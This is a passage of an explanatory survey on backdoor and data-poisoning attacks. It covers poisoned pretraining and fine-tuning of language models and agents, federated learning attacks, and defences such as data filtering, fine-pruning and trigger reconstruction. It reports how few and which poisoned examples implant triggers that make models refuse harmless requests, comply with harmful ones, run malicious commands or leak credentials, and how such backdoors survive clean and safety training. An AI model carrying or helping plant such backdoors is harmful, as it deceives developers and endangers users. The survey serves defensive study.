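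*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found clearer limits, using a backdoor that makes a model reply to Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

Too little clean data was also a problem. Gemma-3-4b-it never answered in German after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, and longer training didn't help. With 2,500 poisoned examples among 97,500 clean ones, it answered in German 92% of the time in a single run. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a better guide to the result than their share, but it doesn't determine the result alone.

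### Clean training and safety training

The success rates so far are for models immediately after poisoning. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining several Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR of the German backdoor fell slowly from nearly 100%, at a pace that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took longer than the last.

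Clean data weakened the backdoor more in fine-tuning. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the ASR close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting the poisoned examples at the end worked when there were 100 or more, but not when there were 20. The most successful attacks spread them evenly through the training data.

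To imitate safety training, the researchers treated German answers as the harmful behaviour and fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the ASR to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it to nearly zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

This kind of training works directly against the backdoor's behaviour, although the training data doesn't contain the trigger. Real safety training also works directly against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. But a developer who doesn't know that a model will produce gibberish or run a particular command has no reason to train against that behaviour. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed realistic safety training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive, including those of *Sleeper Agents* (2024). In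 that paper, backdoors survived more often in larger models.

In its own account of the study, Anthropic stresses that the behaviours were low-stakes and the models no larger than 13 billion parameters. It leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main constraint is getting chosen text into the training data at all, not the number of documents, since somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the result makes data poisoning more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data.

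### Why random sampling can understate the risk

Souly and colleagues generated their poisoned documents at random. Muhamed and colleagues tested how much the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the choice of poisoned examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeatedly with the same clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples, changing only which examples they poisoned. Across three target behaviours, the ASR ranged from 3% to 80%.

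| Target behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Average ASR, random sets | ASR, selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | 9 | 900 | 20% | 80% |
| Output a destructive command | 9 | 900 | 29% | 69% |
| Agree to harmful requests | 5 | 1,000 | 34% | 58% |

Researchers usually draw the poisoned examples at random and report the average success rate. That average applies to an attacker who also picks at random. An attacker who can compare sets of examples beforehand will use one of the best sets, which may be so rare that a random sample misses them, since there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples from the 900 candidates in this study.

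In a smaller version of the refusal test, with four poisoned examples and 200 clean ones, 82% of the random sets had an ASR of exactly 0%. Someone who tried three random sets would have a 55% chance (0.82³) of seeing no success, and might conclude that four poisoned examples are harmless. The average ASR over 1,500 random sets was 4% and the highest was 39%, while the set the researchers selected reached 72%.

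Examples also affect each other, so a set can be much stronger or weaker than you would expect from its individual examples. Four copies of the best single example had an ASR of 0%. One set the researchers built had an ASR of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Random sets are unlikely to contain the combinations that work best. Lee, Tsai and colleagues report in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) that the choice of examples also matters for models that write code, especially at very low poisoning rates.

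The gap between selected and random poisoned examples is probably smaller when the attack uses more of them. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number that gave a meaningful attack success rate (ASR), where small changes have the largest effect. If a random set already succeeds on 99% of inputs, selection can raise the ASR by at most one percentage point.

The attacker must also be able to run many trials on a suitable model. The researchers estimated the computing cost at roughly $75 to $150, which is a small obstacle. Sets chosen for Llama transferred only partly to other models. They beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine models for two of the behaviours, and on four of nine for the destructive command.

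With so little poison, the amount of clean data mattered again. When the researchers doubled the clean data but kept the selected sets, the ASR fell to 0% if each update used the whole dataset. With the small batches that developers normally use, some runs still reached up to 71%. The near-constant number of poisoned samples that Souly and colleagues found therefore doesn't hold when there is barely enough poison for the attack to work.

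Their failure with 100 documents likewise shows only that 100 random documents were too few. A carefully chosen 100 might have worked, but this is a guess, because Muhamed and colleagues did not test pretraining.

### Refusals, slanted text and harmful answers

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to train into a model, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Li and colleagues compared several more demanding behaviours under the same training conditions. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using five types of trigger for each behaviour. The table gives averages over the four models and, for the backdoored versions, over the five triggers as well.

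| Target behaviour | No backdoor, with trigger | Backdoored, without trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Range with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 54% | 55% | 98% | 88–100% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0.5% | 0.7% | 85% | 45–99% |
| Compliance with a harmful request | 39% | 34% | 87% | 79–96% |
| Text with a slanted sentiment | 2% | 2% | 48% | 5–92% |

Labelling sentiment is an ordinary classification task, and 18 of the 20 backdoors for it had an ASR of at least 95%. Only three of the 60 backdoors for the other three behaviours, which require the language model to write text, reached that rate.

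For harmful requests, the ASR has to be compared with the baseline rate (the first column of figures). Mistral-7B-Instruct already complied with 83% of them before poisoning, so its average ASR of 89% shows little about the backdoor. Llama-2-13B had a baseline of 16%, so its average ASR of 90% is mostly due to the backdoor. This test also used a high proportion of poisoned data, with 400 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones. However, cutting the poisoned examples to 100 lowered the ASR of a single-word trigger only from 87.9% to 82.7%.

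Slanting the tone of a text was the hardest behaviour to implant, and success depended on the trigger. A made-up word worked 65–92% of the time, but a phrase stating the current year worked only 5–13%. Li and colleagues suggest that numbers are not distinctive enough for a model to connect with a behaviour. That can't be the whole reason, because the same phrase succeeded on at least 79% of harmful requests in every model.

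Makhlouf and colleagues later repeated the harmful-request test with the single-word trigger. Their ASR for Mistral-7B was 89.1%, close to the 89.8% in the original. They did not reproduce the compliance rate without the trigger, which shows how well the backdoor stays hidden. Their model complied with only about 21% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, compared with 58% in the original.

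Editing the weights directly was less reliable on language models than on image classifiers, where DFBA reached 100% on every dataset. Li and colleagues tested BadEdit, an attack of this kind, on film reviews. Its ASR was about 99% on GPT-2 but 61–71% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the edited model gave the target label to 48% of reviews even without the trigger. The researchers used settings from the original GPT-2 experiments, so an attacker who tuned them for Llama might do better.

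### Code and agent actions

Success rates on code depend on how much the attacker wants the model to do. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on CodeBERT, a small model for program code, had an ASR of 100% with 1% of the data poisoned, but the task was to summarise code in words. Muhamed and colleagues tested a more realistic threat, making Qwen3-4B insert a malicious command into the code it wrote. With 12 poisoned examples and 200 clean ones, the best of 1,200 random sets reached 47% and a selected set reached 67%.

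They also backdoored a shopping agent to buy a particular expensive item whenever a user asked for sneakers. Two poisoned shopping sessions were enough for an ASR of 91%, compared with 84% for the best of 750 random pairs. Rates can be higher when the attacker trains the agent. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites a study of agents called SilentCall, which secretly sent out login credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

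These attackers all controlled fine-tuning data or the training itself. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker poison only the pretraining data, as in the gibberish experiments. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using clean data for all the later training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

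Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. They consider this appropriate because an agent in use meets the trigger many times. The final success rates were:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing a company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string in text the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

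The success rate for a single response can be much lower. A score of 92.7% over 32 tries could mean an average single-response rate anywhere from about 8%, if every prompt is equally vulnerable, to 92.7%, if the agent always responds to a given prompt in the same way. Models trained on clean data never produced the command, so the score needs no correction for a baseline rate.

The style of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the trigger. With a different style and the same amount of poison, the 4-billion-parameter model's score for the file path was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. Success rates rose with model size in every configuration, whereas the gibberish backdoor was about equally strong in Souly and colleagues' three larger models.

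At 0.1%, the attacker also supplies far more poison, about 100 million tokens, which is over 200 times as many as the 250 gibberish documents contain. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare string succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries each. In the gibberish attack, a similar amount of text was enough to backdoor every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

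Factors besides the harder behaviour could also explain this gap. Hu and colleagues measured success after instruction and safety training, while Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor before any such training. Hu and colleagues say the earlier backdoors survived later training, but the earlier study's simulated safety training nearly eliminated the one in Pythia. The 1.4% also comes from a single training run using the rare string, which was already the weaker trigger at the full dose. Hu and colleagues did not test the file path at the lower doses, so it might need far less poison than these figures suggest.

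## Federated learning under realistic conditions

Researchers have retested near-perfect success rates most directly in federated learning, where several parties train one model without handing over their data. In the horizontal form, each party holds different records of the same kind, as when thousands of phones each store their own user's messages. In the vertical form, the parties hold different information about the same people, as an insurer, a hospital and a maker of fitness trackers might. In both forms, a dishonest party can poison its own contribution, and the others cannot inspect the data behind it.

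### How a client plants a backdoor

Horizontal training runs in rounds. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some randomly chosen participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, meaning the change in the weights. The server then adds a weighted average of the updates to the model:

$$G_t=G_{t-1}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\Delta_i$$

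Here *G*ₜ is the model after round *t*, *K* is the number of clients in the round, Δᵢ is the update from client *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that client's share of the round's data. This method is called federated averaging, or FedAvg.

A malicious client can add a trigger to some of its own examples, relabel them and train on them as usual. But its update counts for only a tenth of the average when a round has ten equally weighted clients. In the next round the server may pick ten honest clients, whose updates can weaken the backdoor further. Many published attacks assume conditions that remove these obstacles. Some let the attacker take part at fixed intervals or in many consecutive rounds. Others give the attacker control of 20% to 50% of all clients, or multiply the malicious update by a large factor so that it survives the averaging.

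*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) challenged the assumption that an attacker could control a large share of the clients. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would need 250 million phones. The paper put the practical upper limit at 0.1% (still a million phones) for an attacker who only poisons the data on the phones, and at 0.01% (100,000 phones) for one who breaks into the phones and edits the model updates they send.

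The attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested did limited damage at realistic levels of compromise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% manipulated their updates, even though the server used plain averaging. The researchers attribute this to the random selection of clients, which leaves many rounds with no compromised client. If a server picks 50 clients per round and 0.1% of all clients are compromised, only about 5% of rounds include one.

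These attacks aimed to lower the model's overall accuracy, though, and the paper did not test backdoors. A backdoor may survive with less malicious influence, because it involves inputs that honest clients probably never see, while an attack on overall accuracy has to overcome what honest clients teach the model about ordinary inputs.

### Two calculations about random selection

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the sunglasses attack) applies similar reasoning to backdoors. Its first calculation covers attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. If ten of 100 clients are picked per round, an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round.

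That number treats the ten picks as independent, so it is the smallest one for which

$$\sum_{k=4}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}\ge 0.99,$$

where *p* is the share of compromised clients. A server that never picks the same client twice in a round lowers the requirement slightly, to 69. An attacker with only ten clients would have four or more of them in about 0.8% of rounds. Over 2,000 rounds, the length of the CIFAR-10 training in the study, that is about 16 rounds, probably too few and too scattered for an attack designed around constant cooperation.

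The second calculation is about attacks that last several consecutive rounds. If the server picks 10% of clients each round, the chance that it picks a particular client in all five of five given consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Chen and colleagues call this almost impossible.

But an attacker with several clients doesn't need the same one each time. If 10 of 100 clients are compromised, at least one takes part in about 67% of rounds, and the chance of having at least one in each of five given rounds is about 13%. The calculation therefore counts strongly against attacks that need the same client in every round, but much less against attacks that any of the attacker's clients can continue.

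### Idealised and practical settings compared

To measure the effect of realistic conditions, Chen and colleagues built TFLlib, a test framework with six backdoor attacks and six datasets of images, text and tables. They used 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious. The server picked ten clients at random each round and used FedAvg with no defence against poisoning. This is common, since 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed list no such defence.

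In the ideal setting, all clients have a similar mix of classes, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical setting, the mix varies from client to client, slower devices train less, and some updates never reach the server. FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, is an exception because it keeps its natural division by writer in both settings.

Because the attack success rate (ASR) can change from round to round, the researchers average it over the last tenth of training and call the result backdoor specificity accuracy (BSA). Backdoor specificity variance (BSV) measures how much the rate fluctuates over the same rounds. Apart from a small rounding detail, the definitions are

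$$\text{BSA}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}\text{ASR}_t,\qquad \text{BSV}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}\left(\text{ASR}_t-\text{BSA}\right)^2}$$

where *T* is the total number of rounds and *m* is a tenth of it. Despite its name, BSV is a standard deviation. Suppose the ASR alternates between 100% and 40%. A paper that reports only the last round could give 100%, while the BSA is 70% and the BSV 30 percentage points. A backdoor that works 70% of the time in every round has the same BSA but a BSV of zero.

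In the ideal setting, several attacks had a BSA close to 100% on many datasets, with little fluctuation. The results in the practical setting were much more mixed:

| Dataset | Contents | Practical setting |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | Several attacks keep a high BSA, but success can fluctuate strongly |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters | Success can fluctuate strongly |
| IMDB and AGNews | Film reviews; news articles | Several attacks keep a high BSA, and the stronger ones cost little clean accuracy |
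| Texas100 | Hospital records | EdgeCase stays effective at little cost; DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin have a much lower BSA |
| Purchase100 | Shopping histories | DBA reaches a high BSA at one share of malicious clients, but clean accuracy collapses there; Replace is largely ineffective |

EdgeCase uses rare inputs as its trigger. DBA divides the trigger into pieces, one for each malicious client. Neurotoxin is designed to place the backdoor in weights that honest training seldom changes, and Replace multiplies the malicious update. Adding malicious clients did not reliably improve any of these attacks. On Purchase100, DBA's success rose and fell as the share of malicious clients increased.

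Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to random selection. But by their description, malicious clients went through random selection in both settings, which differ only in how uneven the clients are. If so, the comparison shows that unevenness weakens many attacks, but it doesn't measure how much random selection adds. The central idea of Replace is to multiply updates, which their practical threat model rules out, so its poor results are unsurprising. They also don't specify the triggers or the share of poisoned examples on each malicious client, either of which could change the results considerably.

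### Optimised triggers stay strong

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give exact figures for similar conditions. They randomly selected clients, 10% of them malicious, and attacked a model for 300 rounds after it had finished ordinary training. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds, with client updates combined by plain averaging.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
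| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| DBA | 37.8% | 0.2% |
| EdgeCase | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| IBA | 100% | 97.6% |

The fixed-patch attack most closely resembles BadNets, which reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 in ordinary training with 0.3% of the data poisoned. In this federated setting, the fixed patch reached only 58.2%, even though malicious clients poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each of their batches. Averaging with honest updates probably explains much of the gap, though ordinary training also differs in other ways.

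DBA is the clearest case of a success rate that depends on an assumption, here about when attackers take part in training. In the original experiments, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, at fixed intervals, and DBA was stronger than an attack with one shared trigger. It was weaker when Dao and colleagues selected clients at random, but its success rate rose again when they restored conditions like the original ones.

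They also found errors in published code. The official version of A3FL let poisoned images take impossible pixel values, and correcting this made the attack significantly less effective. The Neurotoxin study used the same dataset to train the backdoor and to test it.

A3FL and IBA nevertheless reached an ASR close to 100% on CIFAR-10, and IBA did so on FEMNIST too. Both calculate a trigger to suit the current shared model, and the malicious clients have to coordinate to keep it consistent. But these triggers also work partly as adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, they had success rates of up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything. From a 60% baseline, poisoning can add at most 40 percentage points.

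The ASR also stayed above 95% on both text tasks, next-word prediction and tweet sentiment classification, when 10% of clients were malicious and multiplied their updates. This agrees with the high BSA that Chen and colleagues found on their two text datasets, though they did not assume that attackers would multiply updates.

All these experiments probably overstate what an attacker could achieve in a network of phones. A share of 1% to 10% is at least ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical for poisoned data. Such a share is more plausible in a small federation, where one dishonest organisation out of 20 makes up 5%. Small federations also usually include every participant in every round, so random selection would not hinder the attacker. However, their members are typically companies or hospitals bound by contract, with professionally maintained software.

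### Vertical participants usually don't know the labels

In vertical federated learning, one participant, called the active party, defines the task and holds the labels. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict how risky an applicant is. The company recruits a healthcare centre and a maker of wearable devices as passive parties.

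Each passive party feeds its data about a customer into its own small network and sends the insurer the output, a list of numbers called an embedding. The insurer's network combines the embeddings into a prediction. During training, the insurer sends each passive party information on how its embedding should change to reduce the loss, and the party adjusts its network accordingly. The passive parties never see the insurer's labels or each other's data.

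A dishonest wearables company could add a trigger pattern to some of its embeddings during training, so that the insurer's network learns to associate the pattern with "low risk". The insurer needs a new embedding from the company for every prediction, so the company can add the trigger whenever it likes, which gives it a great advantage over most attackers.

The attacker can't change labels, however, because the insurer holds them. To teach the model the association, it has to put the pattern on customers the insurer has already labelled "low risk", much as in a clean-label attack, and so it has to know who they are. Zhao and colleagues point out that the active party doesn't have to explain the task, so a passive party may not know how many classes there are, let alone what they mean.

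Yet every attack they reviewed assumes some of this knowledge. Some need one labelled example of the target class, others need several, and a few need examples from every class or access to the probabilities that the active party's network produces. The attacker then infers further labels from the embeddings or from the corrections it receives during training. *BadVFL* (2023), which introduced one of these attacks, reports that about 60% of the inferred labels must be right for the backdoor to succeed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that none of the published attacks is feasible for a passive party with no knowledge of the task.

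That conclusion depends on how secretive the active party is. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker can realistically get a few labelled examples, because the parties agree on a common goal and typically share some examples before training. Others may be for sale or publicly available. In the insurance case, an employee of the wearables company could apply for a policy and learn the outcome, which might provide the one example some attacks need. Whether a passive party knows nothing or a little probably varies by contract, and neither paper surveys real contracts.

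### Nine attacks on six datasets

Researchers usually test attacks on vertical federated learning with ordinary datasets that are artificially split. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), for example, cuts CIFAR-10 pictures down the middle and gives each of two parties one half. Companies don't divide photographs this way in practice, and the two halves of a picture are much more alike than a person's hospital record and step count.

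Zhao and colleagues therefore built BVBench, a benchmark that adds five datasets with natural divisions between the parties. KUHAR contains sensor recordings of 18 human activities and PTB-XL contains heart recordings in five diagnostic classes. They ran nine attacks with the same training procedure and granted each attacker whatever label knowledge its inventors had assumed. These are the attack success rates:

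| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackSplitVFL | 88.0% | 100% | 72.1% | 98.8% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| LMP | 92.0% | 69.4% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 96.2% | 99.97% |
| PMP | 49.6% | 29.8% | 42.5% | 32.9% | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| LFBA | 26.3% | 21.1% | 7.9% | 78.4% | 95.1% | 98.4% |
| BadVFL* | 57.2% | 26.2% | 6.8% | 73.6% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| HijackVFL | 64.1% | 38.9% | 7.8% | 28.8% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
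| BAEVFL | 68.1% | 27.5% | 5.6% | 27.9% | 33.3% | 70.0% |
| VILLAIN | 10.0% | 15.1% | 0.04% | 26.3% | 40.9% | 55.3% |
| BadVFL | 15.5% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 49.9% |
| *One divided by the number of classes* | 10% | 25% | 5.6% | 20% | 33.3% | 50% |

(BadVFL* is the attack from the paper that cut the pictures in half; its inventors also called it BadVFL.)

The last row gives the average score expected without a backdoor, because this ASR includes the target class and gives every class equal weight. BAEVFL's scores on KUHAR and Vehicle match that baseline almost exactly, so on average its trigger gave the attacker no control there. On KUHAR, six of the nine attacks scored below 8%. On NUSWIDE, which has two classes, a score of 55.3% is barely above the score expected without an attack.

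Eight of the 45 results on realistic datasets reach a 95% success rate, and six of those eight are on Vehicle and NUSWIDE, which have only three classes and two classes respectively. Earlier papers often reported success rates above 80% on CIFAR-10, but here only two attacks exceed 80% on it and none reaches 95%. Since the earlier papers used the same dataset, unfamiliar data can't explain the whole decline. Much of it comes from running every attack under one common set-up instead of the one its inventors chose.

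That common set-up may put some attacks at a disadvantage. The researchers reused the CIFAR-10 settings on the other datasets instead of tuning them for each one. VILLAIN's original experiments used a different network and training algorithm, and its score of 10.0% on CIFAR-10 suggests that it did not work at all in the new set-up. Still, a passive party can't choose the active party's network, so an attack that works only with a particular network is of limited use.

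Several attacks also made the model worse on clean inputs. BVBench measures this with the F1 score, averaged over the classes. The score for a class combines how many of its members the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that class. On KUHAR the average was 62.9% without an attack, and five of the nine attacks lowered it by more than 20 points. VILLAIN lowered it to 12.4% on KUHAR and from 43.9% to 26.2% on PTB-XL. An active party would very likely notice drops this large.

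Success was also unstable. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% in one epoch and was back at 100% two epochs later. Label knowledge mattered too. Making LFBA's labels 20% less accurate could reduce its success rate on Vehicle by more than 25%, but even perfect labels did not make it work on Satellite.

### Stronger attacks remain possible

BackSplitVFL is the main exception among the nine. It succeeded on at least 72% of inputs on every dataset, and its largest drop in clean performance was 9.5 points, on Satellite. However, it needs several labelled examples of the target class, and its triggered embeddings look abnormal. For the more successful attacks in general, a simple measure of an embedding's size separated triggered embeddings from clean ones almost perfectly, but this helps only if the active party checks it.

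Liu and colleagues propose a different kind of attack, in which the passive party follows the rules throughout training and only records its own embeddings. Afterwards it replaces a customer's embedding with one typical of the class it wants. They report 2 to 50 times the success of three earlier attacks, and high performance even with 32 passive parties. The active party gets the same wrong answer as in a backdoor attack, although this is not strictly a backdoor because the attacker implants nothing. At least four of the five datasets are standard image collections, so the objection about artificial data still applies.

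Zhao and colleagues outline how an attacker might work without any labels. The attacker could group similar customers, give each group its own trigger, and find out after deployment which trigger produces which prediction. They tested existing attacks on several targets at once, and most did badly. On Satellite, BackSplitVFL succeeded 100% of the time for the most common class and failed for all the others. They do not rule out a better attack design, and they warn that vertical systems are not yet well protected.

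### What carries over to ordinary training

The size of this decline does not apply to centralised training. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) notes that a backdoor is harder to implant in federated learning than in centralised training because the attacker can't be sure how the server combines updates or which clients it will select. Someone who poisons an ordinary training set has neither problem, and the network trains on the poisoned pictures in every epoch unless the owner removes them. The 58.2% success rate of a fixed patch in a federation therefore doesn't cast doubt on BadNets' 100% on CIFAR-10.

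Not knowing the labels is also less of a problem in ordinary poisoning, since the attacker often supplies the label or can see what the picture shows. It is a problem when an outsider leaves material on the web for an unknown developer and has to guess the developer's classes. Federated attackers have advantages too, since a malicious client controls its own training and a malicious passive party can present the trigger at will, which someone who poisons a dataset usually cannot do.

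The effect of letting someone other than an attack's designers choose the conditions does carry over beyond federated learning. It also sharply reduced the success of clean-label attacks in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The case for reporting stability also applies to ordinary training, since WaNet's success rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seeds.

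## Whether backdoors survive further training and defences

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) so far are for models that nobody had tried to clean. A model's owner can filter the training data, train the model further, prune it or search it for a trigger, and can screen inputs once the model is in use. *BackdoorBench* reports the largest set of results on such defences, with 11,492 attack-defence pairings across 12 attacks, 16 defences, four architectures and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs in 43 classes.

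The benchmark scores each defence with a defence effectiveness rate (DER):

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\text{drop in ASR}-\text{drop in clean accuracy}+1}{2}$$

If either figure rises, its drop counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 50%, and one that cuts the ASR from 100% to zero without lowering clean accuracy scores 100%. The benchmark also records how many triggered inputs the model classifies correctly after the defence. If the model stops classifying a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" but classifies it as "yield" instead, the ASR falls but the car is not much safer. Such errors were most common on Tiny-ImageNet, which has the most classes.

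### Filtering the training data

Activation clustering is a typical filter. The owner first trains a network on the suspect data, then sorts the network's internal representations of the images in each class into two groups. *BackdoorBench* explains that the poisoned images should form the smaller group in the attacker's target class. The owner deletes that group and trains a new network on the rest.

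Activation clustering depends on the poisoned images being a minority of their class. If an attacker relabels 5% of CIFAR-10 as ships, the "ship" class contains 2,500 poisoned images and 5,000 real ones. At 10%, the two groups are about equal, so their size no longer shows which one to delete. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 500 images per class, a poisoning rate of 1% adds 1,000 poisoned images to the target class. Deleting the smaller group would then remove the real images and keep the poisoned ones. This may partly explain why, in *BackdoorBench*, the attack success rate after activation clustering mostly rose with the poisoning rate. The researchers' explanation is that filters tend to miss more poisoned images when there are more of them.

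A filter also has to find nearly all the poisoned examples. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) counts a detector as successful if it finds more than 80% of them. If there were 2,500 poisoned images, a successful detector could still miss almost 500, and BadNets needed only 150 to reach an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10. The paper separately requires a successful defence to bring the ASR below 20%, which is a stricter test, but an attacker who can retry may still succeed.

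Other defences act during training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* proposes one that sets aside the examples whose loss falls fastest at the start and later trains the network to unlearn them. *BackdoorBench* tested it on CIFAR-10 against a clean-label attack called the label-consistent attack. All 500 images it set aside were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were at 5%, so the defence trained the network to unlearn 500 clean images instead of the backdoor.

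### Fine-tuning and pruning

An owner who receives a finished model can fine-tune it on a small set of trusted, clean images, which in *BackdoorBench* is 5% of the training set. This training neither reinforces nor penalises the response to the trigger, so the backdoor may fade as the weights change. But if the model already classifies the images correctly, the loss is small and the weights hardly change.

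Fine-pruning removes some neurons before fine-tuning. Poisoned and clean images tend to activate different neurons, so the owner runs clean images through the network to find neurons that stay almost inactive. The owner removes these one at a time, stopping before clean accuracy falls too far, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. A third method, neural attention distillation (NAD), fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.

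*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tested all three on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. These are its results for SIG, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.27% | 84.48% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.37% | 90.80% |
| Fine-pruning | 26.20% | 89.10% |
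| NAD | 10.66% | 90.02% |

Fine-tuning seems to have nearly eliminated the backdoor and improved the model. The poisoning rate probably explains both effects. SIG poisons only the target class, and 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, the whole of one class, so the network was trained on no clean images of that class. A network that is normally about 93.7% accurate but gets every image of one class wrong would score about 84%, close to the 84.48% in the table. Fine-tuning then supplied the missing clean images, which strongly pushed the network to change what it had learned about the class. The owner would not have had this advantage if the attacker had left half the class clean.

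One of the main conclusions of *BackdoorBench* is that a higher poisoning rate can make an attack easier to defend against. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and one other defence, the ASR after the defence first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply. *BackdoorBench* explains this using the label-consistent attack. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored model classified 99% of the trusted images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%, so fine-tuning changed it more. This attack also poisons only the target class, so a 10% rate again means that the entire class is poisoned. The explanation is sound for that case, but it may not apply to dirty-label attacks, which leave the real images of the target class unchanged.

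Less poison can leave a backdoor that is harder to remove. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 with at most 5% of the images poisoned. Without a defence, the Blend attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.82%. Four of the nine defences brought it below 10%, one left it at 66%, and four left it above 80%. The defence with the lowest ASR, 0.19%, also reduced clean accuracy from 93.66% to 73.23%, yet its defence effectiveness rating (DER) was still 87%. Only one of the nine brought the ASR below 10% against Input-Aware, an attack whose trigger differs from image to image.

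Most defences in *BackdoorBench* removed BadNets easily, while Blend resisted most of them. The two attacks have similar success rates on undefended models at a 5% poisoning rate, so the undefended ASR is a poor guide to how well a backdoor survives. The number of neurons a pruning method removed also strongly affected both the ASR and clean accuracy, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the accuracy.

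### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, tries to work out the trigger from the model itself. It relies on the idea that a trigger is a shortcut: changing a few pixels is enough to turn any image into the target class, whereas turning a cat into a convincing ship normally takes many changes. For each class *t*, the method searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images to that class:

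$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines where the patch goes, Δ contains the patch's colours, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first part of the formula is small when the network assigns the patched images to class *t*. The second part, weighted by λ, is small when the patch covers little of the image.

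The owner then compares the patches. If the patches for nine classes each cover a quarter of the image and the patch for the tenth covers only a corner, the tenth class is probably the attacker's target. To remove the backdoor, the owner adds the reconstructed patch to clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this directly trains the network to ignore the trigger.

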